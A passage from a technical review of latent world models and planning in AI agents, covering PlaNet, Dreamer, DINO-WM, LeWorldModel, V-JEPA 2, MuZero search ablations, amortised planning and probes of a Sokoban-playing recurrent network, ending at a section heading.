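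There are other ways to improve the sequences. Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, uses all the samples but gives cheaper ones exponentially more weight. Gradient descent uses the derivatives of the model to work out how each action should change. It sounds more efficient, but on the T-shaped block task, known as Push-T, it succeeded in only 28% of Zhou and colleagues' trials, against 86% for the cross-entropy method. (Neither was allowed to replan.)

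### Hidden states that reconstruct images

The hidden state in the cart example contained exactly what the task required. Whether a real system's hidden state does so depends on how the designers train the encoder and the dynamics model.

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, trained PlaNet to reconstruct each camera frame from the hidden state and to predict the reward. PlaNet uses the image decoder only during training. At decision time, the planner works with hidden states and predicted rewards, which makes it fast enough to run ten rounds with 1,000 sequences of 12 actions each, or 120,000 imagined steps for every real action.

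PlaNet's hidden state has a deterministic part, which carries information across many steps, and a random part, which the model samples from a Gaussian to allow for several possible outcomes. Without the random part, the agent did not learn. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the noise may give the plans a safety margin, and warn that a planner can easily exploit the inaccuracies of a purely deterministic model.

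After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet scored 662 at making a simulated cheetah run. D4PG, an agent with no model, scored 524 after 100,000 episodes. At spinning an object with a finger, PlaNet scored 700 and D4PG 985. When the same planner used the true simulator instead of the learned model, it scored 656 on the running task and 825 on the finger task. The learned model therefore didn't lower PlaNet's score on the running task, and perfect predictions would have closed less than half of its gap to D4PG on the finger task. The rest of that gap may be due to PlaNet's short planning horizon. It planned 12 actions ahead, and each action in the finger task lasts two simulator steps, so it ignored any reward more than 24 steps away.

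A model that learns by reconstruction has to keep whatever takes up pixels, whether or not it matters to the task. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, give the example that a robot crossing a room needs information about the layout and the movable objects but not the colour of the walls. A model may also neglect a ball that covers ten pixels, even if the task is to catch it, because the ball adds so little to the reconstruction error.

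Yann LeCun, who proposed much of the work on predicting embeddings described below, argues that reconstructing pixels wastes a model's capacity. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) agrees that exact reconstruction should not be the ultimate goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to find out what a compressed representation has lost.

### Hidden states that predict reward and value

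TD-MPC has no image decoder. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes its successor, TD-MPC2, as optimising action sequences locally, guided by predicted reward and value. The value prediction makes up for the short horizon that limited PlaNet. The planner scores a sequence by adding the discounted rewards along the rollout to the estimated value of its last state, much as MuZero scores a path through its tree.

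As in MuZero, training on rewards and values lets the hidden state omit wallpaper, lighting and anything else that does not affect the reward. But a reward describes only one task, so a model trained to predict the reward for opening a drawer may have discarded information about the cup on the table, which the next task could require.

TD-MPC2 has little to learn from without rewards. Zhou and colleagues trained several models on recordings without rewards and then tested whether they could reach goals given as images. TD-MPC2 failed every trial on the four tasks for which they report success rates. DreamerV3, which can still learn by reconstruction, succeeded every time in the maze and wall tasks and 30% of the time on Push-T. The result shows how much of TD-MPC2's representation comes from rewards, but it isn't a fair test of the model as a controller, since its designers never meant it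 to work without them.

### Predicting embeddings without collapse

A model can also learn to predict the encoder's output for the next image. The loss is ‖p(zₜ, aₜ) − enc(oₜ₊₁)‖², where o is an image and enc is the encoder, so training doesn't require reconstructing pixels or using rewards. Researchers call the encoder's output an embedding and call these models joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

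This loss has a trivial solution, usually called collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector and the dynamics model can predict that vector perfectly. Every plan would then appear to reach the goal.

DINO-WM prevents collapse by freezing its encoder and training only the dynamics model. The encoder, DINOv2, was already trained on a large collection of images. It divides each image into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The patches preserve the spatial detail that manipulation requires. When Zhou and colleagues used DINOv2's single summary vector instead, success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. But a frozen encoder also keeps encoding the textures, lighting and background that it learned to recognise in general images. Fu and colleagues therefore compress the frozen embedding into a smaller hidden state and tie part of that state to the robot's own readings,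 such as joint positions.

LeWorldModel trains the encoder and the dynamics model together. An earlier system of this kind, PLDM, needed seven loss terms. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use two:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

Z is a batch of hidden states and λ is a weight, normally 0.1. The SIGReg term projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a standard bell curve. If the encoder collapsed and mapped every input to the same vector, the values along each direction would all fall on one point, and the penalty would be large.

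LeWorldModel represents each image with 192 numbers. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did better than DINO-WM on Push-T but worse in Two-Room, a simple navigation task. Maes and colleagues suggest that Two-Room has too little variety for the image representations to follow a bell curve in many dimensions.

In tests of what the hidden state retains, the model's prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but a sudden change of colour had no statistically significant effect. A decoder trained afterwards could recover the general layout of a scene from imagined states, but not always the exact angle of the robot's gripper. This supports the roadmap's argument for using reconstruction as a diagnostic tool, since the gripper's angle matters when the robot has to pick something up.

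### Dreamer

The Dreamer agents are PlaNet's successors and also learn by reconstruction, but they use imagined rollouts to train a policy. The policy acts inside the world model, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the predicted rewards. This is background planning, because the agent follows the trained policy in the real environment without generating or comparing futures.

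*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. When the researchers stopped either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the hidden states, they found that the agent relied mostly on reconstruction. In contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that adding a reconstruction loss when training DINO-WM's dynamics model lowered its success on Push-T from 92% to 80%. The two results are compatible because DINO-WM starts with an encoder that already produces useful features, whereas DreamerV3 has to learn its own.

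In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 entirely on recordings of Minecraft. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Training has three phases. In the first, one network learns to compress video frames by reconstructing them from partly hidden versions, and a transformer learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. In the second, the transformer learns to predict the recorded actions and rewards, which produces a policy that imitates the players. In the third, the policy practises inside the model, with each rollout starting from a recorded situation. The policy chooses actions, the transformer generates the resulting frames, and small output networks estimate rewards and values.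 Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value estimate and less likely if it turned out worse, regardless of the margin. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one learned by imitation. The value estimates cover rewards beyond the end of the rollout, much as they do in TD-MPC.

The policy takes its input from the transformer, so part of the world model still runs during play. The transformer encodes what has happened so far but does not have to generate the next frame.

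A policy of this kind responds quickly, but only on tasks it was trained on. DINO-WM's planner accepts any new goal picture without retraining, but needs more computation each time it acts. Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds per plan on one graphics processor, with ten rounds of 100 action sequences.

### Tests on robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested latent planning on physical robots. V-JEPA 2 is an encoder trained on 22 million videos and images. Its developers froze it and trained a dynamics model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and carried no rewards or task labels. The developers then ran the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the data.

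They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations, and with Cosmos, a video-generation model that they combined with the same planning method. These are the success rates from the laboratory where they tested all three, with ten trials per task:

| System | Reach a position | Grasp cup | Grasp box | Pick and place cup | Pick and place box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
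| Octo | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Cosmos | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

(Grasping and pick-and-place were separate tests with their own goal pictures, so the more complicated task can have the higher score.)

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action with 800 samples per round, while Cosmos took four minutes with only 80. At that speed, one pick-and-place attempt with Cosmos would take more than an hour. Because Cosmos had a tenth of the samples, its low scores may reflect the time needed to generate video as much as the quality of its predictions.

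The planner planned only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 centimetres. At each step it chose the movement that it predicted would make the scene look most like the goal picture. This greedy method can't solve pick-and-place tasks, because the arm first has to move to the object and away from the final position. The experimenters therefore divided the task into stages by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the planner worked out the movements. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

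In *LaLa-World*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared more models under the same planning settings. Their model receives actions as text, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so a single dynamics model can learn from robots with different controls. Across five simulated tasks it averaged 72%, compared with 62% for DINO-WM and 28% for LeWorldModel. In a simulated kitchen not in its training data, it succeeded at 41% of reaching tasks and 47% of placing tasks, compared with 16% and 34% for V-JEPA 2-AC. It also planned 13.9 times faster than a generative model with the same training data and image encoder.

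Success rates are hard to compare across papers. LeWorldModel scored 59% on Push-T in Song and colleagues' tests, but 96% in its own paper. Maes and colleagues point out that researchers independently re-implemented the cross-entropy method for at least five recent papers, and that small differences between versions can make comparisons unfair.

### Errors that grow with the rollout

V-JEPA 2-AC's developers had reason to keep the horizon short because a dynamics model usually gets different inputs in planning than in training. During training, it predicts each hidden state from the encoding of a real image. During planning, only the first state comes from a real image, and the model then works from its own predictions. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify this mismatch in *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* as one of the main gaps between learning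 a model and planning with it.

Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and each step also multiplies the existing error by up to L. After H steps the error can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

If L is 1.2, that comes to 7.4ε after five steps and almost 40ε after twelve. Replanning prevents these errors from building up over a whole task, but it doesn't make the later steps of any single plan more reliable.

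The obvious remedy is to train the model on its own predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC does this for two steps at a time, and Jiang and colleagues do it over longer rollouts. Dreamer 4 uses other safeguards. It predicts clean frames directly, because Hafner and colleagues found that the usual method for video models caused subtle errors that built up from frame to frame. They also add a little noise to the earlier frames before generating the next one, which makes the model less sensitive to small errors in the frames it has generated.

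Jiang and colleagues tested existing systems on goals 50 steps away and set the results beside figures for 25 steps, most of which they took from earlier papers:

| System | Push-T, 25 steps | Push-T, 50 steps | Two-Room, 25 steps | Two-Room, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96% | 60% | 87% | 56% |
| DINO-WM | 74% | 14% | 100% | 94% |
| PLDM | 78% | 20% | 97% | 78% |

Compounding error can't explain all of the decline. A more distant goal also gives the planner more sequences to search, and the two sets of figures come from different experiments. DINO-WM's results suggest that the type of movement matters too. It performed well with distant goals when an agent only had to move between rooms, but not when the agent had to push a block, where a slight error about the point of contact can send the block in another direction.

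### Misleading distances and missing obstacles

Optimising too thoroughly can also make a planner choose worse actions. The planner looks for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost, and some sequences have a low predicted cost only because the model is wrong about them. This can happen even when the model is accurate on average, because the search favours sequences whose cost the model underestimates.

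Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, traced an example on Push-T with LeWorldModel. An expert's actions had a latent cost of 4.75. The cross-entropy method reduced the cost to 4.40, but its actions moved steadily further from the expert's, and the largest became 2.32 times the size of the expert's largest. Pham and Bera also mapped the cost of actions close to an expert's and found a region where the cost was low although the predicted result did not match the goal.

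The LEAP planner adds a second check. A decoder converts the predicted hidden states into physical measurements, and the planner compares these with the measurements of the goal. With the same LeWorldModel, average success on four simulated tasks rose from 77.5% with the cross-entropy method to 94.8% with LEAP. However, LEAP also receives the true measurements of the goal and starts from a plan suggested by a network trained on expert actions. The cross-entropy method had neither, so the better cost function may account for only part of the improvement. The good starting point may also explain why LEAP succeeds with a gradient method even though gradient descent did badly in DINO-WM.

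Obstacles cause a different problem. Conventional robot planners check every movement against a map of the free space, but Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) note in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* that a learned model offers no such check. It represents a wall only implicitly, by predicting that nothing moves into it. If that prediction is wrong, the plan goes through the wall, and the error shows up only when the robot acts and takes a new picture.

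Even an accurate model may not help if the robot has to take a detour. If the gripper is on the wrong side of a block, it has to travel around the block before it can push. Until then, the block stays where it is and the cost barely changes. In one of Gao and colleagues' trials, the cost stayed flat for about 60% of the route. The cross-entropy method can't rank the start of such a detour above any other movement unless one of its sampled action sequences happens to include the push too.

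Gao and colleagues tested this kind of planning on a real robot arm with a 5-centimetre cube, using a version of DINO-WM that they trained on about eight hours of the robot's own activity. Of the 30 problems they set, ten required only moving the gripper, ten required a straight push, and ten required a detour before the push. The cross-entropy method and MPPI each solved all ten of the gripper problems, eight of the straight pushes and five of the problems with a detour.

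They then went back to using a tree. Their planner repeatedly picks a random target in a simplified version of the hidden-state space, finds the nearest node in the tree and extends it with a sampled action. The tree therefore spreads into unexplored states even when these are no closer to the goal. A few rounds of the cross-entropy method then refine the best branch. This planner solved 10, 10 and 9 of the ten problems of each kind, though that is a small sample. In simulation, the tree's main advantage was speed. On Push-T, the tree planner solved 47 of 50 problems in a median of 2.3 seconds, while the cross-entropy method solved 46 in 13.3 seconds.

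The tree planner still uses distance between hidden states to determine which branch ends nearest the goal. Gao and colleagues consider this measure the weakest part of their system.

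## How much looking ahead at decision time contributes

MuZero and the robot planners compare possible futures before they act, but the comparison may not improve their choices. By the end of training, MuZero's policy network has learned from a very large number of searches and may already favour the move that another search would select. Researchers can test whether searching still helps by letting the policy network act without it.

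### Switching off MuZero's search

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) ran this test on eight tasks in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In three of them, the agent controls a simulated body to swing up and balance a double pendulum (Acrobot), make a cheetah run, or make a humanoid stand. The other five are Sokoban, 9x9 Go, the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, and Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes.

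Hamrick and colleagues trained five variants of MuZero to separate the effects of its three uses of search: producing targets for the policy network, choosing moves during training (which determines the experience the program learns from) and choosing moves during testing. They scored each task on a scale where a network with random weights gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Variant | Source of policy targets | Moves in training | Moves in the test | Median score |
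|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step of lookahead | policy network | policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | full search | policy network | policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | one step of lookahead | full search | policy network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | full search | full search | policy network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | full search | full search | full search | 100% |

Search during training therefore raised the median from 46.7% to 90.3%, and search in the test added less than ten points. The medians conceal large differences between tasks:

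| Task | Learn+Data | Learn | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6% | −0.1% | 27.7% |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5% | 48.8% | 34.5% |
| Humanoid | 87.7% | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| Sokoban | 88.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5% | 46.0% | 57.7% |
| Cheetah | 94.8% | 88.8% | 75.7% |
| Minipacman | 96.8% | 67.6% | 104.9% |
| Hero | 100.3% | 91.9% | 109.4% |

Of the environments tested, Acrobot and Go depended most on search. Without search, MuZero's win rate against Pachi, a strong amateur-level Go program, fell from 72% to 40%. In Sokoban, which also seems to require planning, the policy network alone still solved 85% of the puzzles, compared with 97% for full MuZero. In Hero, removing search made no difference.

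Acrobot rarely gives any reward, and the Learn variant earned none until Hamrick and colleagues also trained its model to reconstruct observations. The original model was apparently too poor to support long searches. However, the reconstruction loss did not change the overall pattern across the five tasks where they tried it.

These tests used the same environments as training, where a policy network needs the least help. Hamrick and colleagues therefore trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the game's true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but even with it the agents scored well below one trained directly on the test mazes. The search still relied on value and policy networks that,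 like the learned model, had not generalised to the new mazes.

### Longer, deeper and broader searches

A trained agent can also search for longer than it did in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move. It kept getting stronger as they extended the searches to ten seconds, and it gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero, which searches using the true rules of the game. In Atari, the average score levelled off at around 100 simulations, which the researchers suggest was because the Atari models were less accurate.

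Hamrick and colleagues found a similar limit. Across the seven tasks other than Go, agents scored a median of 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations per move than with their normal 10 to 50. Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly, while Minipacman got worse. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator gave a median gain of only about two points over normal MuZero. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but its simulator contains information not shown on the screen, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

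Even in training, search did not have to be deep. Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a fixed depth while keeping the number of simulations the same, then tested the policy network alone. Training with trees two steps deep produced reasonably strong policies even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved results further in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but made them worse in Minipacman. In Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero could learn an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions. When they replaced its search-based training with Q-learning, a model-free method, the final score was much lower.

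The largest failure came when Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one level before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy network, passed the highest value up the tree instead of an average, and played the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. With five simulations, enough to examine the result of each of Sokoban's five actions once, the agent did far worse than one that followed the policy network without searching.

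The collapse also occurred with the true simulator, so errors in the learned dynamics can't explain it. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to the value network, which learned from positions the agent had reached. Actions that the policy rarely takes lead to unfamiliar positions, where the value estimates are less reliable.

For example, suppose the best of five actions is worth 8 points. The policy nearly always takes it, so the value network estimates its value correctly. The other four are worth 5 points each, but each has a one-in-four chance of being estimated at 9. A planner that tries all five and takes the highest estimate will choose wrongly with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%, while the policy alone would rarely be wrong. MuZero's normal search avoids most such mistakes because it runs few simulations of those four actions, to which the policy gives low prior probabilities.

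### Errors in the imagined future

*What model does MuZero learn?* found the same weakness in the dynamics network. The study trained agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. It then compared predicted and actual rewards for sequences of h actions:

error = |Σₖ₌₀ʰ⁻¹ γᵏ(rₜ₊ₖ − uₜᵏ)|,

where r is the actual reward and u the reward the model predicts. For actions the agent itself would choose, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones. At each sampled state, the study also ranked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) by how likely the agent was to take it. The less likely the sequence, the larger the error tended to be.

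In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when used to evaluate the policies the same agents learned later. Searching longer in a model will not find a better policy if the model does not predict that the policy will earn more reward.

To test how well the dynamics network alone could support search, the study replaced MuZero's value estimates with random rollouts inside the model. It ran the search with the usual policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gave every action the same probability. With the uniform prior, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the usual prior, it did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

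The prior therefore hides some of the model's errors by steering the search towards familiar actions. In Cart Pole, the simulated paths had smaller value errors with the learned prior than with the uniform one. In Breakout, MuZero's normal search outperformed the policy network, so that improvement may have come mostly from the value network. The study suggests that learning a dynamics model may help MuZero mainly by giving its value and policy networks a better internal representation, and less by helping it discover new plans.

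*Demystifying MuZero Planning* examined the imagined states by training MuZero with a decoder that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards were accurate after a few imagined moves but had blurry stones after 20. In the Atari games, errors appeared sooner, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even when the hidden state came straight from the real screen.

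The effect of errors in the value estimates on play depends on how they combine. In Go, averaging the values of 15 or 30 successive imagined positions greatly reduced the error compared with using one position, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. Monte Carlo tree search takes such averages, whereas the breadth-first search took the maximum, which favours overestimates. In Pong, averaging did not reduce the error, but it stayed within a narrow range. In Gomoku, the search often continued past the end of the game, and the value estimates remained accurate there too for about ten imagined moves.

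More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but beyond several thousand they reduced scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Averaging over imagined states helps most when their errors differ, and it can't remove an error they all share.

### Paying for planning in advance

If an agent's policy network has already learned which actions a search would select, the agent can act without searching. Amortised planning is appealing in practice because this saves computation at decision time.

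In robotics, choosing actions without search could greatly reduce computation. With its default settings, LeWorldModel tries 9,000 action sequences for each plan, which requires 45,000 runs of its dynamics network. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, replaced this search with a small inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from an earlier and a later state. Their network takes the current hidden state, the hidden state of the goal and the number of steps remaining, and returns the next action.

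To train it, they took a recorded hidden state zₜ and treated the state h steps later as the goal, with h chosen at random up to 50. The network f learned to predict the action the recording contained at time t by minimising

‖f(zₜ, zₜ₊ₕ, h) − aₜ‖².

Training took about 20 minutes per task on one graphics processor and used the same recordings as LeWorldModel. Nguyen and colleagues compared the network with the cross-entropy method on four tasks, using test sets of 50 and 200 episodes:

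| Task | Inverse dynamics, 50 episodes | Cross-entropy, 50 episodes | Inverse dynamics, 200 episodes | Cross-entropy, 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 100.0% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| Push-T | 84.7% | 89.3% | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Moving a cube | 99.3% | 73.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 100.0% | 68.0% | 99.7% | 70.3% |

The inverse dynamics model did better in seven of the eight comparisons and used 100 to 130 times less computation per decision. On most tasks, the cross-entropy method still did worse when it was allowed to search more. Across 12 settings, with up to 30,000 sequences per plan, it reached at most 86% in Two-Room, 68% with the cube and 76% with the arm. It reached 90% on Push-T, but each episode took 35 times as long as with the inverse dynamics model.

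This comparison does not isolate the effect of search. The inverse dynamics model received a new image after every action, while the cross-entropy method received one only after every 25 actions, which gave them 50 and two observations respectively in a 50-step episode. Nguyen and colleagues give this frequent correction as one reason for their success. Their larger search budgets changed the number of sequences and rounds, but the planner still received images just as rarely. The network also learned from expert actions, so it could imitate good behaviour that the planner had to find by searching.

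In this experiment, the network that replaces the cross-entropy method's search was trained to output recorded actions, not the plans that the search finds. It never predicts or compares futures when it acts, so an agent's success on these tasks does not show that the agent looks ahead.

An earlier version of the controller shows why the goal and the number of remaining steps mattered. It inferred actions from consecutive states and planned by drawing a straight line in hidden-state space from the start to the goal. It recovered actions from real pairs of states almost perfectly but planned badly, because the points along the line did not form a path the robot could follow. The final version does not construct a path. Its weakest results were on Push-T, where success fell from 94% for goals five steps away to 70% for goals 50 steps away. On the other three tasks, success stayed at 93% or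 higher. Pushing an object requires a longer sequence of carefully placed contacts, which is harder to produce by choosing one good action at a time.

Some newer systems amortise only part of the planning. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a network to improve a whole action sequence. In each round, it runs the current sequence through the world model, estimates the value of the outcome, calculates how changes to the actions would affect that value, and revises the sequence accordingly. It matched or exceeded the best existing planners in three domains with nine rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for its strongest competitor.

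*LeFlow* (2026) trains a network to generate possible paths from the current state to the goal, and an inverse dynamics model turns them into actions. *LeFlow* then runs the actions through LeWorldModel and scores each candidate by its predicted end state. This last step catches paths that look plausible but do not lead to the goal when the robot tries to follow them.

### Where search at decision time still pays

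A stored policy is most useful when the agent faces situations like those in its training data. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) compared model-free methods and planning in a latent dynamics model on recordings without rewards. The model-free methods did best when they had plenty of high-quality data. Planning generalised better to new layouts, needed less data and was better at combining parts of different recorded routes.

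The result for new layouts seems to conflict with Hamrick and colleagues' maze experiment, in which search helped little. But MuZero's search depends on learned values and a learned policy, and both generalized poorly to the new mazes. A planner that measures distance to a goal state needs neither, although its dynamics model and distance measure still have to work in the new layout.

A separate model can also help when the effects of actions change. In examples from *JEPA-TTT* (2026), such a change caused a frozen world model to predict a higher return for the plan that performed worse. Updating the dynamics network during use corrected the ranking of the plans. The encoder and reward predictor stayed fixed, so the improvement came from better predictions of what the actions would do. The planner could then make better choices immediately, like the maze robot with an updated model.

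Search helps only if its scoring method ranks better plans higher. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested this with robot models that generate actions along with predicted images. For each of 64 situations from four tasks, the experiment generated 16 candidate action sequences and carried out all of them. Choosing at random would have succeeded 50.2% of the time, and a perfect selector 59.4%. A learned value function reached 51.6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

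In 51 of the 64 situations, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so no selector could have made a difference. In the other 13, some candidates succeeded and others failed, but the value function did little to help pick the successful ones. Generating more futures would require more computation without fixing that problem.

### When the planner and the policy diverge

Planning during training also changes which actions the value network learns about. In TD-MPC2, the planner controls the robot and collects the data, but the value network estimates the return from following a separate policy network. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these estimates with the returns the policy actually earned over 100 episodes and found that they were much too high on difficult tasks. The error was 15% for a simple hopping robot with four action dimensions, 231% for a trotting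 dog with 36, and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61.

Lin and colleagues use a small example to show how a good planner can delay the correction of the value estimates it depends on. A map has two end states, and the value network overestimates the worse one. From a start on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead always reaches the better end state and collects 10 points. It never visits the other one, so the error remains. From a start on the right, the same error leads it to the worse end state. A policy that followed the value estimates without planning would have visited the overestimated state at once and learned its true value.

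Their remedy is to train the policy to choose high-value actions while staying close to the actions the planner has taken, so the value network evaluates fewer actions that are missing from the data. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) later compared this method with TD-MPC2. The method scored 852 to TD-MPC2's 196 on a humanoid running task, and 902 to 210 on a sloping surface. On the hardest balancing task, both scored about 100.

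Removing the planner from training can also make value estimates less accurate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used a much stronger policy to test value networks from TD-MPC2 on a task where a simulated dog has to run. A network trained without planning greatly underestimated that policy's returns and gave nearly the same value to every episode. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller, probably because the planner's random samples had led the agent to try better actions. Whether the values are too high or too low, they are least reliable for actions the agent has seldom tried.

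To account for this uncertainty during planning, Boyalakuntla and colleagues' agent uses several value networks and lowers a plan's score when they disagree about its final state. The researchers also changed the training so that the values draw on more observed rewards and the policy imitates successful episodes more strongly. Together, these changes raised the average score from 98 to 387 on the hardest balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task, but lowered it from 852 to 658 on the running task. Results on the balancing and hurdles tasks varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 255 and 200.

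## Plans that emerge in a Sokoban-playing network without a built-in model

MuZero and the robot planners can look ahead because their designers gave them a model and a procedure for using it. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network that had neither. It learned by trial and error, mainly on the puzzle game Sokoban, and came to behave like a planner in several ways. Other researchers have since examined the hidden state of networks with the same design and found routes for the boxes there, many moves before the agent carries them out.

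### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner is stuck, and a box in a narrow passage can block access to everything behind it. Always pushing the nearest box to the nearest target may make a level unsolvable on the first push. Memorising solutions doesn't help, because a program generates the levels at random and the test levels are new.

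Guez and colleagues called their network the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Most later work examines a version with three layers. Each layer is recurrent, meaning it carries its hidden state from one move to the next. The hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. Each layer updates these numbers mainly with small filters that cover a square and its immediate neighbours, but it also receives averages and maxima from the whole board.

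Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. Each run is a tick. If s is the hidden state, i the encoded picture of the board and f one run through the layers, then

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ).

The network applies nine layers per move and can continue unfinished computation on the next move. After the third tick, a small output network turns the hidden state into a policy and a value estimate.

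The agent earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and receives a small penalty for every move. The training never rewards the network for predicting the next board.

### Behaviour that suggests planning

Guez and colleagues argued that a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and do better with more time. They tested the DRC for all three.

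After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of unseen levels. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN with a search tree built into the network, solved 57%, and a value iteration network solved 56%. But an ordinary deep image network with no memory solved 96%, so a high score is weak evidence of planning. Generalisation is somewhat better evidence. When trained on only 10,000 levels, the DRC had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while the gap for a version with one layer and one tick was 33.5 points. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the full network lost 3.5% of its performance and the small one lost 18.5%.

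In the third test, Guez and colleagues gave the network extra time by holding the agent still at the start of a level while the network processed the same picture repeatedly. Up to ten of these "thinking steps" raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A recurrent network whose hidden state did not follow the layout of the board did not improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the DRC and measured a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps.

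The network gets no new information from seeing the same picture a second time, so the improvement must come from further computation. That computation could be a search for a solution or a slow process of recognising what is on the board.

### Arrows on the floor

To find out what the extra computation does, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and probed it for two facts about every square. These are the direction of the agent's approach when it next steps onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either answer can also be "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do and are known only once the level is over, so a probe that finds them at the start is reading a prediction.

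The 160-weight probes for single squares of the hidden state did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the raw-board probes a great deal but hardly improved the hidden-state probes. The network therefore stores information about what will happen at each square in the matching position of its hidden state.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list, with one entry for each upcoming action. Probes with 10,240 weights, which read a whole layer at once, predicted these actions only slightly better than the raw-board baseline. The network seems to store its plan less as a list of moves than as directions tied to squares on the board.

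The arrows change from tick to tick. In one level, they first marked the shortest route for a box, down a corridor to a target. But the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side it had to push from next. Over the following ticks, the arrows disappeared from the corridor and a longer route formed. In other levels, two boxes started with routes to the same target, and one of them then switched to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a route during play, the network found a way around it. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, it sometimes kept to the old route.

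Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the network evaluating plans. They designed the levels and selected the examples, so the pictures show that such changes can happen but not how often. In the first of two more systematic measurements, they held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The arrows predicted the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went by.

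The second test used levels with a dead-end corridor. One box and one target were at the far end. Another target was in the entrance, with a box beside it and the agent next to the box. Pushing that box onto its target immediately earns a point but seals the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long, and three when it was 14. We would expect this pattern if information about the far box had to travel back along the corridor before it could affect the first push. It is hard to explain as slow recognition of the board.

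### Changing the route

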